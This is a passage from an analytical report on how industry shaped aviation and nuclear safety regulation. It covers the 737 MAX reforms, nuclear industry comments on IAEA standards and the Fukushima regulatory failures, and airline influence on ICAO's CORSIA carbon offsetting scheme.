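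The three claims about non-commercial standards (that companies do not vote on them, write them or determine their content) could all be true of Annex 8, but the MAX shows that a company could still have great influence over how a national regulator applies it. ICAO's system then spreads the result to other countries, because almost all of them count the state of design's approval as evidence. Nuclear regulators rely on operators in a comparable way, but no single country's approval of a reactor carries as much weight abroad.

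### What changed afterwards

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes during certification. The FAA must approve individual members of ODA units, and company managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. These rules address the failures over MCAS quite directly, but they will work only if the FAA has engineers who can recognise a doubtful assumption.

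Two months later, the inspector general still thought that "much work remains" on certification guidance (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In 2024 it updated the system safety rule, 23 years after its advisory group had proposed a new one.

Boeing also won a change to the act. Under the act, the FAA could not certify a new airliner without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022, and two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing asked for relief, and Congress removed the deadline for both versions on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Boeing had a real safety argument as well as a commercial one, because a mixed fleet with two alerting systems could confuse pilots. It obtained the exception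 from its own legislature and had no need to approach ICAO.

Other regulators became less willing to follow the FAA. In September 2020, authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review Boeing's proposed pilot training, Good Morning America reported. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Brazil's ANAC followed within days, but Transport Canada and the EU's EASA waited until January 2021. Both let pilots disable a distracting stall warning if it went off by mistake, which the FAA's procedure did not allow.

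EASA ran its own flight tests and examined the whole flight control system, not only Boeing's changes to MCAS. It also said it would make more of its own assessments of safety-critical parts in future American projects. This changes how EASA uses the bilateral agreement, and ICAO did not have to amend anything to allow it. Authorities that cannot afford test pilots will find it harder to make their own assessments, and they will probably go on relying on the FAA, EASA or both.

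The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in 2025 for three years. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing them in alternate weeks. It did so even though a further audit by the inspector general had found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

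In the alternating weeks, inspectors check whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design. An inspector in 2018 would have had no reason to reject an aircraft because of MCAS, which the FAA had already approved as part of the design. The rules on disclosure and delegated design findings therefore matter more for preventing another such failure than who signs for each aircraft.

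## How has the nuclear industry affected the standards and the regulators who apply them?

The nuclear industry's influence is easier to show in the work of national regulators than in the text of IAEA standards. Regulators depend on operators for most of what they know about a plant, and in Japan that dependence contributed to the Fukushima accident. The public record on the standards is incomplete, but a few comments can be traced part of the way from proposal to text.

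### Clearance levels

When a nuclear site closes, its owner has to dispose of large amounts of steel and concrete that contain only traces of radioactivity. Clearance levels set how much radioactivity this material may contain and still leave the site as ordinary scrap or rubble. A higher level lets a company sell steel that it would otherwise pay to bury. A related concept, exemption, covers material and activities so harmless that the rules never need to apply to them.

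In 2004 the IAEA published a guide that set concentration levels for radioactive substances. Its experts started from a dose of about 10 microsieverts a year, a small fraction of natural background radiation. They then modelled how people might come into contact with the material and calculated the concentration of each substance that would give that dose.

In *WNA Working Group Position Statement on Removal from Regulatory Control of Material* (Saint-Pierre and Coates, 2006), the World Nuclear Association accepted the dose in principle and wanted every country to adopt the guide, because scrap metal crosses borders. But it argued that when modellers make a cautious assumption at every step, actual doses are far below 10 microsieverts, so the permitted concentrations could be significantly higher. It was not convinced that the IAEA had allowed for this.

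The association published this two years after the 2004 guide, so it cannot have affected the guide's numbers, and it doesn't seem to have changed the later ones much either. For caesium-137 and cobalt-60, two of the most important substances in decommissioning, the guide set 0.1 becquerels per gram, and the IAEA's 2014 basic radiation safety standards have the same figure. The IAEA has since replaced the guide with separate guides on exemption and clearance, after asking governments whether to merge the two drafts.

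The industry had access to IAEA officials. Saint-Pierre and Coates list two of them as corresponding members of the association's radiological protection group. The officials may only have wanted to know what industry thought, and judging by the numbers, access does not seem to have brought the association what it wanted. Determining whether companies influenced the 2004 guide while the IAEA was drafting it would require their comments on the drafts.

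### ENISS and the emergency requirements

The record is fuller for a plan to revise the IAEA's requirements on nuclear emergencies. ENISS, the European licence holders' group, sent seven comments on the plan in May 2025. The table, based on the IAEA's *DS558 Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2025), gives the results of comments from ENISS and five governments.

| Reviewer | Comments | Accepted, in full or with changes | Rejected |
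|---|---|---|---|
| ENISS | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Egypt | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Indonesia | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| South Africa | 2 | 1 | 1 |

ENISS did worse than the Swedish and German authorities but no worse than the Egyptian and Indonesian ones. The count overstates its failure, though. The IAEA rejected three of ENISS's comments because the agency had removed the annexes they referred to, and it promised to consider two more when drafting the standard.

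The one successful comment had some commercial importance. The plan proposed to refine the "graded approach", under which precautions should match the size of the hazard, to suit small reactors and other new designs. ENISS wanted the same passage to consider safety improvements at existing plants and the lower risk of releases from recent large reactors. Operators would save money if this eventually led to lighter emergency arrangements around those plants. ENISS may also be right that the risk has fallen.

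Sweden's regulator commented on the same paragraph, but pointed out that the existing requirements were already technology-neutral and applied to new designs. The IAEA accepted both comments with modifications. Its table doesn't reproduce the new paragraph, so we can't tell from it whether ENISS or Sweden got more of what it wanted. Indonesia's regulator warned that claims of advanced safety might make emergency planning seem unnecessary. The IAEA rejected that comment for the plan, but again promised to consider it during drafting.

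All of this concerned a plan for a standard, and the IAEA was still handling comments on it in November 2025, according to its *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2025). ENISS may have influenced the plan, but there is no final wording to compare.

### Comments on reactor design and licensing

In the record for a guide on radiation protection in reactor design, a change can be traced to the comments that prompted it. Germany asked for a stronger treatment of the criteria for acceptable radiation doses, and Britain's regulator asked for something similar. The IAEA's *DS524* (2021) gives the text of two new paragraphs written in response, under which designers should demonstrate that doses stay within the limits in normal operation and in accidents.

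ENISS complained that the draft used the term "dose constraints" without a clear definition. The IAEA answered by citing its existing basic standards and the paragraphs it had added in response to Germany. The visible new wording in this exchange came from governments and increased what was expected of designers, while ENISS received an explanation but no visible new wording.

Member states later sent about 350 comments on the same guide, 23 of which came from Rosatom under Russia's name (IAEA (2023)).

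ENISS lost a more important argument over a guide on how regulators should work. It wanted the guide to cover generic licensing, in which a regulator assesses a design once for use at several sites, and international cooperation on licensing. The IAEA rejected the request, citing state sovereignty.

The industry had its best-documented access during the revision of IAEA requirements after Fukushima. The industry body ENISS (2016) reported that it took part in consultations on the drafts and in the working group that the nuclear safety committee, NUSSC, set up to deal with comments. It therefore helped to process comments as well as submit them. But the revised requirements were stricter. Designers had to make the layers of protection more independent of each other and leave larger margins against extreme natural hazards. ENISS may have prevented even stricter requirements, or may have supported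 most of the changes, since its members also had reason to fear another Fukushima.

Existing plants usually get some relief from new rules. The plan for the next revision of the design requirements, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), acknowledges that it may not be practicable to apply every new requirement to plants already operating or under construction. Instead, a periodic review should identify "reasonably practicable" improvements. This benefits operators, but also governments that would otherwise have to close plants or pay for alterations. ENISS has said it wants to help define "reasonably practicable" in Europe, and that definition could benefit its members more than most changes to IAEA wording.

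These cases do not establish that an industry comment substantially changed a final IAEA standard, but they are too small a part of the record to rule it out. A systematic study would be feasible for some standards, because GRS, the German nuclear safety organisation, lists comments and IAEA responses for each stage on pages such as GRS's *DS508*. Some of the industry's own records are less accessible. WNTI, the nuclear transport association, keeps a set of its comments behind a login and planned to tell its members which proposals for the new transport regulations had succeeded (WNTI, 2025).

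### Why regulators depend on operators

A nuclear operator writes the safety case, the documented argument that its plant is safe. The operator chooses the accident scenarios, subject to the regulator's rules, and runs computer simulations of how the reactor would respond. It also holds the maintenance records, the measurements and most of the knowledge of what has gone wrong. The regulator reviews what the operator submits, asks questions and inspects the plant.

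The operator writes the safety case because it has prime responsibility for safety, and a regulator that wrote one would be checking its own work. But the regulator then sees the plant largely through the operator's documents, as the FAA saw the 737 MAX largely through Boeing's. The IAEA's *GSG-13 Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* calls for a regulator that is independent, "fully resourced and technically competent". Countries new to nuclear power need years to build one, and in the meantime the vendor will probably know far more about the reactor than the officials who license it.

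Technical support organisations such as GRS in Germany, Bel V in Belgium and VTT in Finland reduce this dependence. They employ specialists who assess safety for regulators. These specialists can repeat an operator's accident calculation with a different computer code, or vary an assumption to see whether the result changes. The regulator can then challenge the operator's result as well as ask how it was calculated.

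These organisations also help governments follow the IAEA's work. *Analyse und Auswertung der Entwicklung des IAEO-Regelwerks* (Robbert, 2025) describes a GRS project, funded by the German environment ministry, to analyse how the agency's standards develop. Germany's two successful comments on the emergency plan came from that ministry with input from GRS. Egypt and Indonesia might have had better results with similar help, although the IAEA mostly cited timing and scope when it rejected their comments.

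A support organisation still needs the operator's data. If nobody tells it about a cracked pipe, a second computer code won't find the crack.

WANO, the operators' association, keeps its peer review reports confidential, so some of the frankest information about plants never reaches the public. It argues that staff will speak more openly about mistakes if the reports can't reach the press or be used by regulators for enforcement. This is plausible, and a regulator that demanded every report might get blander ones. But outsiders can't check whether a plant fixed the problems its peers found. The IAEA runs comparable reviews at governments' invitation and normally releases the reports after 90 days unless the government objects, so reviews don't have to be confidential for operators to take part.

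### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled most of the emergency power supply, and the cores of three reactors melted. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

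TEPCO had built Fukushima Daiichi to withstand a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 it raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The same year, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along that part of the Japan Trench. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

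TEPCO's managers asked the engineering society to study the matter further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company told NISA about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators lacked independence from both the operators and the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also found that power companies had been improperly involved in producing the 2002 method, which became the basis for judging whether plants were safe, and that NISA had accepted the method without examining it.

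TEPCO's silence about the 2008 calculation explains only part of NISA's failure. According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power, but NISA did not order the company to act. NISA therefore had enough information to ask for better protection, even without the 15.7-metre figure. More engineers might have helped it judge the risk, but it also needed to be willing to impose costs on TEPCO.

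Japanese courts took a more cautious view of the tsunami estimate. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives in March 2025, after lower courts had doubted that the earthquake warning was reliable enough to require them to shut the plant. Criminal guilt is much harder to establish than bad regulation, and TEPCO could have protected its electrical rooms against flooding without shutting the plant for good. Still, the estimate looks more decisive now than it did to some engineers in 2008.

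The IAEA had reviewed Japan's regulatory system in 2007. Its mission considered NISA effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear energy, in line with IAEA standards, but suggested making that independence clearer in law. It also recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the separate Nuclear Safety Commission. If the parliamentary commission was right, the mission's overall judgement on independence was badly wrong. Such missions need a government invitation and last only days, so they are better at comparing laws with standards than at finding out whether officials stand up to companies.

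The IAEA's 2015 report on the Fukushima accident criticised a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable. It also found that several organisations shared responsibility for regulation in a way that left their authority unclear. These findings are milder than the Japanese parliamentary commission's charge of collusion. This may be because the IAEA answers to its member governments, including Japan's, and had itself reviewed Japan's regulatory system four years before the accident. The difference may also come from what each body could investigate, since the commission could summon Japanese witnesses and the IAEA could not.

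IAEA standards already called for an independent regulator before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but Japan applied them poorly and the IAEA had no power to make it do better. In 2012, Japan replaced its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry.

### The promotional mandate and the agreement with the WHO

The IAEA's Statute gives the agency the tasks of promoting atomic energy and setting safety standards, which creates a conflict of interest even without influence from companies. Critics argue that an organisation that promotes nuclear power will be too lenient on safety. Defenders reply that promotion requires safety, because an accident in one country damages nuclear power worldwide, and that separate departments handle the two tasks.

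The IAEA plans to revise its reactor design requirements and intends to invite staff from its Department of Nuclear Energy, which runs the industry track on small reactors, to join the drafting team or advise on engineering. The department's engineers know the designs, and the committees will still review the text. But an industry proposal developed in that track could reach the draft through IAEA staff.

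Campaigners have paid more attention to a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO). It requires each agency to consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement" when planning work in which the other may have a substantial interest. Critics read this as an IAEA veto over research on the health effects of radiation. Some of them held a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva for about ten years, mainly because they thought the WHO had failed to investigate Chernobyl properly.

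The WHO replies that the agreement does not subordinate it to the IAEA and that it has similar agreements with other organisations. The text supports much of this reply. It binds both sides equally, requires consultation, and preserves the WHO's right to concern itself with international health work "in all its aspects". The WHO also published a 2013 assessment of Fukushima that estimated higher lifetime risks of some cancers for infants in the most affected places, which is evidence against the IAEA having an effective veto.

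That does not completely answer the critics, since the WHO could avoid a disagreement by not proposing the research. Showing that this happened would require evidence of projects that the WHO dropped or changed after consulting the IAEA. The agreement alone shows only that the IAEA had an opportunity to object.

### Pressure to loosen radiation limits

Most radiation protection rules are based on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. At the commonly used rate of about 5% per sievert, the 10 microsieverts used to set the clearance levels would cause a fatal cancer or comparable harm in one person in two million. Under a threshold model, the extra risk at that dose could be zero.

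The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. Scientists have trouble testing this at low doses, because such a small effect would be hard to detect among the many cancers with other causes. The model supports the rule that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit, so dropping it would weaken the case for spending money on further reductions.

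The industry has long had doubts about the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. In 2006 Saint-Pierre and Coates called it a prudent assumption that may overestimate the risks of very low doses. They therefore argued against applying the 10-microsievert criterion rigidly, but they did not ask the IAEA to abandon the model.

The recent American pressure came from the president. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk and on the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule, and gave it until November 2026 to finish a wider revision of its regulations. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to drop LNT. Reactor developers stand to gain from looser limits, and some have lobbied for lighter regulation, but the order is government pressure because the president used his authority over the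 regulator.

In Britain, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called for "pressure from the very top of government" to overcome obstacles to regulatory reform. It described both regulators and industry as willing to change. The reviewers had evidently heard companies' frustrations, so government pressure for reform may also reflect industry requests. Faster or less repetitive regulation would not necessarily allow higher radiation doses.

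European regulators have been dealing with industry more directly. In November 2025 their association, WENRA, held a joint session with the industry group ENISS and agreed to cooperate on small reactors (WENRA, 2025). WENRA's members are also working on how safe these reactors must be, given that they may be built closer to towns. A month later the head of France's regulator called for stable standards and rules proportionate to risk, both of which the industry wants, but also for preserving regulators' independence, according to ASNR's *Olivier Gupta invited at the 20th anniversary of ENISS* (2025). Such cooperation could change regulators' views without visible pressure.

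The American dispute had not visibly changed IAEA standards by late 2025. The agency's November 2025 plan for the reactor design requirements marks several related standards as under revision, but not the basic radiation safety standards of 2014. The IAEA's long-term plan for the standards does provide an opportunity to change them. It calls for a review of the Safety Fundamentals against developments in radiation safety, and says standards should protect people without "unduly limiting" facilities, activities or "innovative developments". The 2006 Fundamentals had a similar phrase about facilities and activities but did not mention innovation.

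A change to LNT would be harder to make at the IAEA than in Washington, because the agency's radiation standards largely follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), and American officials would also have to persuade other governments on the IAEA's committees. However, the Japanese parliamentary commission found that Japan's power companies had helped pay for Japanese ICRP members to travel to ICRP meetings. The payments do not show that those scientists changed a recommendation, but they would have given the companies a way to cultivate the experts whose advice the IAEA later turns into standards.

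## Did the airline industry shape ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme?

Airlines probably had a large influence on what kind of climate scheme ICAO adopted, but less on which countries it covers and how much airlines must offset. Under the scheme, called the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), airlines buy carbon credits to cover part of their emissions. Industry influence is easier to test here than in the nuclear standards because IATA, the airlines' association, published its main requests and ICAO published its members' decisions, although much of the technical work between those two stages took place in a closed committee.

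### How CORSIA works

CORSIA applies to carbon dioxide from flights between two participating countries. When the sector's emissions on those routes exceed a baseline, each airline has to buy credits. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else has avoided emitting or has removed from the atmosphere, for instance by protecting a forest. Airlines need fewer credits if they use approved lower-emission fuels. They report their emissions every year and settle their obligations every three years.

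The table follows ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025).

| Phase | Countries taking part | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–2023 | Volunteers, rising from 88 to 115 | 2019 emissions |
| First, 2024–2026 | Volunteers, rising from 126 to 130 | 85% of 2019 emissions |
| Second, 2027–2035 | All countries with substantial international traffic, plus volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions |

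In the second phase, the least developed countries, small island states, landlocked developing countries and countries with little international traffic stay exempt unless they volunteer. CORSIA also exempts airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year, very small aircraft, and humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. New airlines are exempt for up to three years. No one else has to offset the exempt emissions.

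Until 2032 the calculation has two steps:

- The sector's growth factor is the sector's emissions in that year minus the baseline, divided by the sector's emissions in that year.
- An airline's offsetting requirement is its own emissions in that year multiplied by the sector's growth factor.

An airline that has not grown since 2019 therefore offsets the same share of its emissions as one that has doubled in size. From 2033, each airline's own growth will count for 15% of the calculation.

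The choice of baseline greatly affects how much airlines must offset. Suppose, for illustration, that the sector emits 100 units in 2019, 45 in 2020 because of the pandemic, and 110 in a later year. The last column is for an airline that emits one million tonnes in that later year.

| Baseline | Level | Growth factor | Tonnes to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (original rule) | 72.5 | 34.1% | 341,000 |
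| 2019 alone | 100 | 9.1% | 91,000 |
| 85% of 2019 | 85 | 22.7% | 227,000 |

### The European scheme and IATA's alternative

The European Union brought aviation into its emissions trading system in 2012. Airlines and governments outside Europe objected to including flights between Europe and other continents, and the EU suspended that part while ICAO looked for a global alternative. Emissions trading requires an airline to hand over permits for all its covered emissions, though it may receive some permits free, whereas offsetting requires it to pay only for the share above a baseline.

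In IATA's 2013 *Resolution on the Implementation of the Aviation “CNG2020” Strategy*, the airlines asked governments to adopt one global scheme instead of separate national and regional ones. They preferred mandatory offsetting, said that no scheme should raise general revenue or suppress demand for air travel, and proposed average emissions from 2018 to 2020 as the baseline.

The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, welcomed the resolution and told governments to match it, according to Eco-Business' *Airlines seek carbon market to curb post-2020 pollution*. Governments moved more slowly than IATA had asked. The 2013 ICAO Assembly agreed only to develop a scheme and decide on it in 2016.

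ICAO's *Resolution A39-3* later recalled that the Assembly had told the ICAO Council to take into account "the proposal of the aviation industry". This is unusually direct evidence that an industry text entered the process, although the Council was also supposed to examine other options.

Even the scheme's aim had an industry precedent. According to IATA (2022), airlines adopted a goal of carbon-neutral growth in 2009, under which net emissions would stop rising even as traffic grew. A year later, ICAO adopted a similar goal for 2020 onwards. Governments may have arrived at it independently, but they did not impose it on a reluctant industry.

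### The 2016 agreement

In June 2016, IATA published a more detailed list of requests in its *Resolution on the Development of a Global Market-Based Measure for International Aviation*. The table compares these requests with what the Assembly agreed that October, relying mostly on the restatement in ICAO's *Resolution A41-22*.

| IATA's request | ICAO's decision |
|---|---|
| A mandatory global offsetting scheme | Offsetting from 2021, but voluntary for countries until 2027 |
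| A phased start, with equal treatment of airlines on the same route | Adopted |
| Exemptions for small operators, small aircraft and new airlines | Adopted |
| A baseline averaged over two or three years | Average of 2019 and 2020 |
| No shifting of exempted emissions onto other airlines | Adopted |
| Annual reporting and a three-year compliance cycle | Adopted |
| Regular reviews | Every three years from 2022 |
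| Wide access to credits, including all UN credits | UN credits allowed if they meet ICAO's criteria |
| Possibly a review if costs exceed a set level | Safeguards against an "inappropriate economic burden" |
| No regional or national schemes alongside it | A stated preference for a single global scheme |

The match is close, but part of it is weak evidence of influence. Governments had been negotiating for almost three years by June 2016, so IATA may have asked for things that were already in the draft. Some items, such as exempting tiny operators, would probably appear in any sensible scheme. IATA also left governments to settle the most divisive question, which was how to share the burden between fast-growing and slow-growing airlines.

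The airlines' clearest defeat was their failure to secure mandatory participation, and it made the scheme weaker. *Montreal aviation CO2 deal meets signatory-state resistance, NGO criticism* (King, 2016) reported that China worried the deal would hold back its development, while the EU and its allies wanted a faster timetable. Russia, India, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that would not join the voluntary phases.

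Argentina, Venezuela, India and Russia also entered reservations. The reservations reduced the scheme's expected coverage to about three-quarters of emissions from 2021 to 2035, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Global aviation climate measure an uncertain first step* (2016). The group, which campaigns on carbon markets, complained that governments had dropped explicit language on international oversight and environmental safeguards.

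The first countries to volunteer for the scheme included the United States, China and 44 European countries, Wings Magazine reported. Europe had threatened to keep its own emissions trading system if the ICAO talks failed, which gave airlines a strong reason to want a deal. Air Canada's director for environmental affairs told the magazine that the airline would accept "a bit of pain" in return for a global consensus, because it feared a patchwork of rules.

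In 2016, 66 countries with more than 86% of international traffic had volunteered for the offsetting scheme, according to ICAO's *Global Market-based Measure (GMBM) Scheme*. By mid-2020 the number had risen to 85, but Gordon-Harper put their share of international aviation at 76.6%. The loss of China would explain much of that fall. China was among the early volunteers but does not apply the scheme, according to *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme*, a 2022 statement by the European campaign group Transport & Environment.

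Three years after the original deal, the 2019 Assembly declared CORSIA the only global market-based measure for international aviation emissions, which was close to what IATA wanted. Environmentalists criticised some EU delegates for not pointing out that this could undermine Europe's own system, according to Australian Aviation's *ICAO member states endorse carbon-offsetting scheme* (2019). China, India and Brazil were among the countries that recorded reservations to the resolution.

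### The 2020 change of baseline

The pandemic was going to make 2020 emissions so low that the two-year average would fall well below the level governments had expected. With a lower average, airlines would have to offset much more once traffic recovered.

In *COVID-19 and CORSIA* (19 May 2020), IATA asked ICAO to use 2019 alone as the emissions baseline in every phase. It estimated that the original rule had become about 30% more stringent than governments had intended, and warned that countries might leave the scheme if it cost too much. S&P Global reported that IATA expected the change to save airlines $15 billion.

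The EU's member governments backed the 2019 baseline on 9 June. They wanted to keep countries committed to the pilot phase and called the change "crucial to maintaining a similar level of ambition", according to CMS's *EU adjusts CORSIA baseline for CO2 emissions for aviation to 2019 only* (2020). On 30 June the ICAO Council agreed to use 2019 emissions for the pilot phase only. It wanted more data before deciding on later years (ICAO, 2020).

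Gordon-Harper described the decision as a response to IATA's request. InfluenceMap's *Climate Negotiations at UN's Aviation Agency at Risk of 'Capture' by Industry* (2022) went further and argued that ICAO's language appeared to reflect IATA's positions. The timing suggests some influence. The shared language is weaker evidence, because ICAO took the central phrase, "inappropriate economic burden", from its own earlier resolution. But the safeguard clause in that resolution resembles the cost safeguard that IATA had floated in 2016, so an industry idea may have helped airlines four years later.

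IATA also had a reasonable argument. Before the pandemic, forecasters expected emissions to be higher in 2020 than in 2019. If 2020 emissions had been 104 in the illustration above, the baseline would have been 102, so using 2019 alone was slightly stricter than what governments had expected. Keeping 2020 in the baseline would have made airlines pay more because they had hardly flown that year, an unintended result of how the rule was drafted.

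However, the change also removed the offsetting that governments had expected in the pilot phase. EDF, an American environmental group, calculated that airlines could have expected, before the pandemic, to offset 78 million tonnes over those three years. The Irish Examiner reported in September 2025 that CORSIA had not yet required any airline to use a credit, partly because the 2024–2026 cycle was still running. IATA would say that the scheme was meant to cap net emissions, not to sell credits, and that the collapse in flying cut emissions by far more than the missing credits would have. That is true for the pandemic years, but it is a poor reason to keep the looser baseline until 2035.

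### The 2022 compromise

In August 2022, IATA asked for the scheme's baseline to stay at 100% of 2019 emissions until 2035, arguing that a lower one would divert money from better aircraft and fuels. Governments' positions appear in ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 18* (2022).

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| 54 African countries | 2019 emissions as the baseline, and no adjustment for an airline's own growth |
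| Eight Arab countries | The same |
| 44 European countries, including the EU's members | The same level of ambition as the original agreement |
| United States | A clear baseline, with no retreat from carbon-neutral growth from 2020 |
| New Zealand | Ambition kept or strengthened |
| India | A reassessment of the baseline and growth factors in light of the pandemic |
| China | National plans in which each country would define its own rules |
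| Russia | A gradual move away from CORSIA, which it said drained capital from the industry |

Three countries belong to both the African and Arab groups, so 59 countries wanted the same baseline as IATA. Not all of them were fully committed to it. Kenya and Rwanda, for example, also signed a paper with the EU, the United States and others that called for the greatest possible environmental ambition.

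Before the Assembly, ICAO's Council considered four options and chose 85% of 2019 emissions as a compromise, GreenAir News reported. At the Assembly, IATA withdrew its paper and supported the compromise. China asked for amendments that would have let each country choose its own calculation method, but most countries did not support them. Only China and Russia objected to the final resolutions.

In the illustrative figures, IATA asked for a growth factor of 9.1% instead of 34.1%, and got 22.7%. Airlines therefore got a little less than half of the reduction they wanted.

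IATA had also proposed new wording for the clause that made CORSIA the only global measure. Its text would have "precluded" duplicative regional schemes, defined to include measures on any emissions that CORSIA covered or exempted. The Assembly kept the old wording, which says only that a single global measure avoids a possible patchwork. This is one of the few places where an outsider can compare an industry draft with the final text.

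Airlines had different interests in the other part of the deal. Governments reduced the weight of each airline's own growth from 2030, which helps fast-growing airlines at the expense of slow-growing ones. The ICAO Secretariat described this as compensation for the stricter baseline. IATA had suggested adjusting the same factor, but African and Arab governments wanted to remove the factor altogether, and many of their countries' airlines presumably expected to grow quickly.

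IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, said the agreement would cost airlines significantly more. Transport & Environment thought it was far too weak and estimated that airlines would offset only 22% of international aviation emissions in 2030. It calculated that the new baseline would add €1.70 to a ticket from Europe to the United States, compared with €2.40 under the original one. EDF regretted the missed opportunity but said the deal had "averted backsliding".

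### The 2025 Assembly and the cost in 2026

At the 2025 Assembly, IATA wanted to protect the scheme more than to change it. It asked ICAO to reaffirm CORSIA as the only market-based measure, oppose new taxes and levies, and encourage more countries to join. It also wanted governments to issue more letters of authorisation, in which the country hosting a carbon project promises not to count the same reduction towards its own climate target. Airlines cannot get enough usable credits without these letters.

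The Dominican Republic, Malaysia and Singapore co-sponsored IATA's paper. Groups of 54 African and 21 Arab countries also opposed competing schemes or taxes. A coalition that included the EU supported CORSIA as the only global measure and wanted host countries to authorise credits promptly. But China wanted future reviews to reconsider the 2022 baseline, and Pakistan worried about the cost to developing countries.

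The Assembly did most of what IATA had asked. It kept the clause on a single global measure, urged governments to speed up the letters, and expressed "overwhelming concern" about taxing aviation to pay for climate policy. With so many governments on the same side, it is hard to tell how much difference IATA's paper made. The United States also had its own objections and, according to GreenAir News, rebuked ICAO over climate finance and warned against global levies.

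Airlines entered 2026, the last year of CORSIA's first phase, still supporting the scheme but worried about the supply and price of credits. ICAO's 2025 review found that the estimated cost remained within the range of earlier analyses, including the one governments considered in 2016, which suggests the scheme has not turned out unexpectedly expensive. But IBA, an aviation consultancy, has warned that airlines face major offset costs from 2027, according to GreenAir News.

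If credits cost $20 each, the airline in the example would pay about $4.5 million for the year with the 85% baseline, and $1.8 million with the baseline IATA wanted. Its actual bill will depend on how much the whole sector emits and how many letters of authorisation governments issue, neither of which it controls.

### What happens inside CAEP

ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), which advises the Council, does much of the technical work behind these decisions. Its members come from governments, and outside organisations attend as observers. According to InfluenceMap, seven industry groups but only one environmental group, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA), could attend in 2022.

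CAEP also has eleven working groups, whose membership ICAO does not publish. *Revealed*, a press investigation reposted on e-mc2.gr, used LinkedIn profiles to identify three employees of Saudi Aramco and one of Adnoc, another state oil company, in the fuels group. Oil companies have an interest in that group's work because airlines can reduce their obligations under CORSIA by using "lower carbon aviation fuels", a category for fossil fuels produced with fewer emissions. The profiles do not show what those employees proposed.

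In its 2022 paper to the ICAO Assembly, IATA said that it and the wider industry had devoted "substantial time and resources" to CAEP's working groups and technical analysis for CORSIA. It was "gratified to have played a critical role" in developing, adopting and implementing the scheme. IATA may have exaggerated its role, but critics can fairly cite this account as evidence of industry influence.

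The press cannot attend CAEP's meetings, and Transport & Environment said ICSA risked permanent exclusion if it broke its non-disclosure agreement. ICSA therefore cannot easily warn other campaigners about a proposal in time for them to oppose it. Trade associations sign such agreements too, but they have less need for public pressure.

InfluenceMap counted seven industry delegates for every environmental delegate in 2019, ten in 2022 and 14 in February 2025. The manufacturers' association alone sent 41 people to the 2025 meeting, more than any country, while environmental groups sent five.

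The ratios are sensitive to very small changes in attendance. If two more environmentalists had attended in 2025, the ratio would have been about ten to one, as in 2022. Industry's share of all delegates is steadier, at about 31% both in 2025 and across the four plenaries combined. Both measures count only attendance, but a delegation of 41 can cover several technical discussions at once, as WNTI's smaller team did at the IAEA.

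ICAO has defended the secrecy, in addition to repeating that only countries make decisions. Its spokesperson told Eco-Business in 2022 that non-disclosure agreements are "not unusual" in standard-setting because people need to discuss privileged technical information freely. In 2025, ICAO added that some of this information is commercially sensitive and that it broadcasts the Council's and Assembly's reviews of the results.

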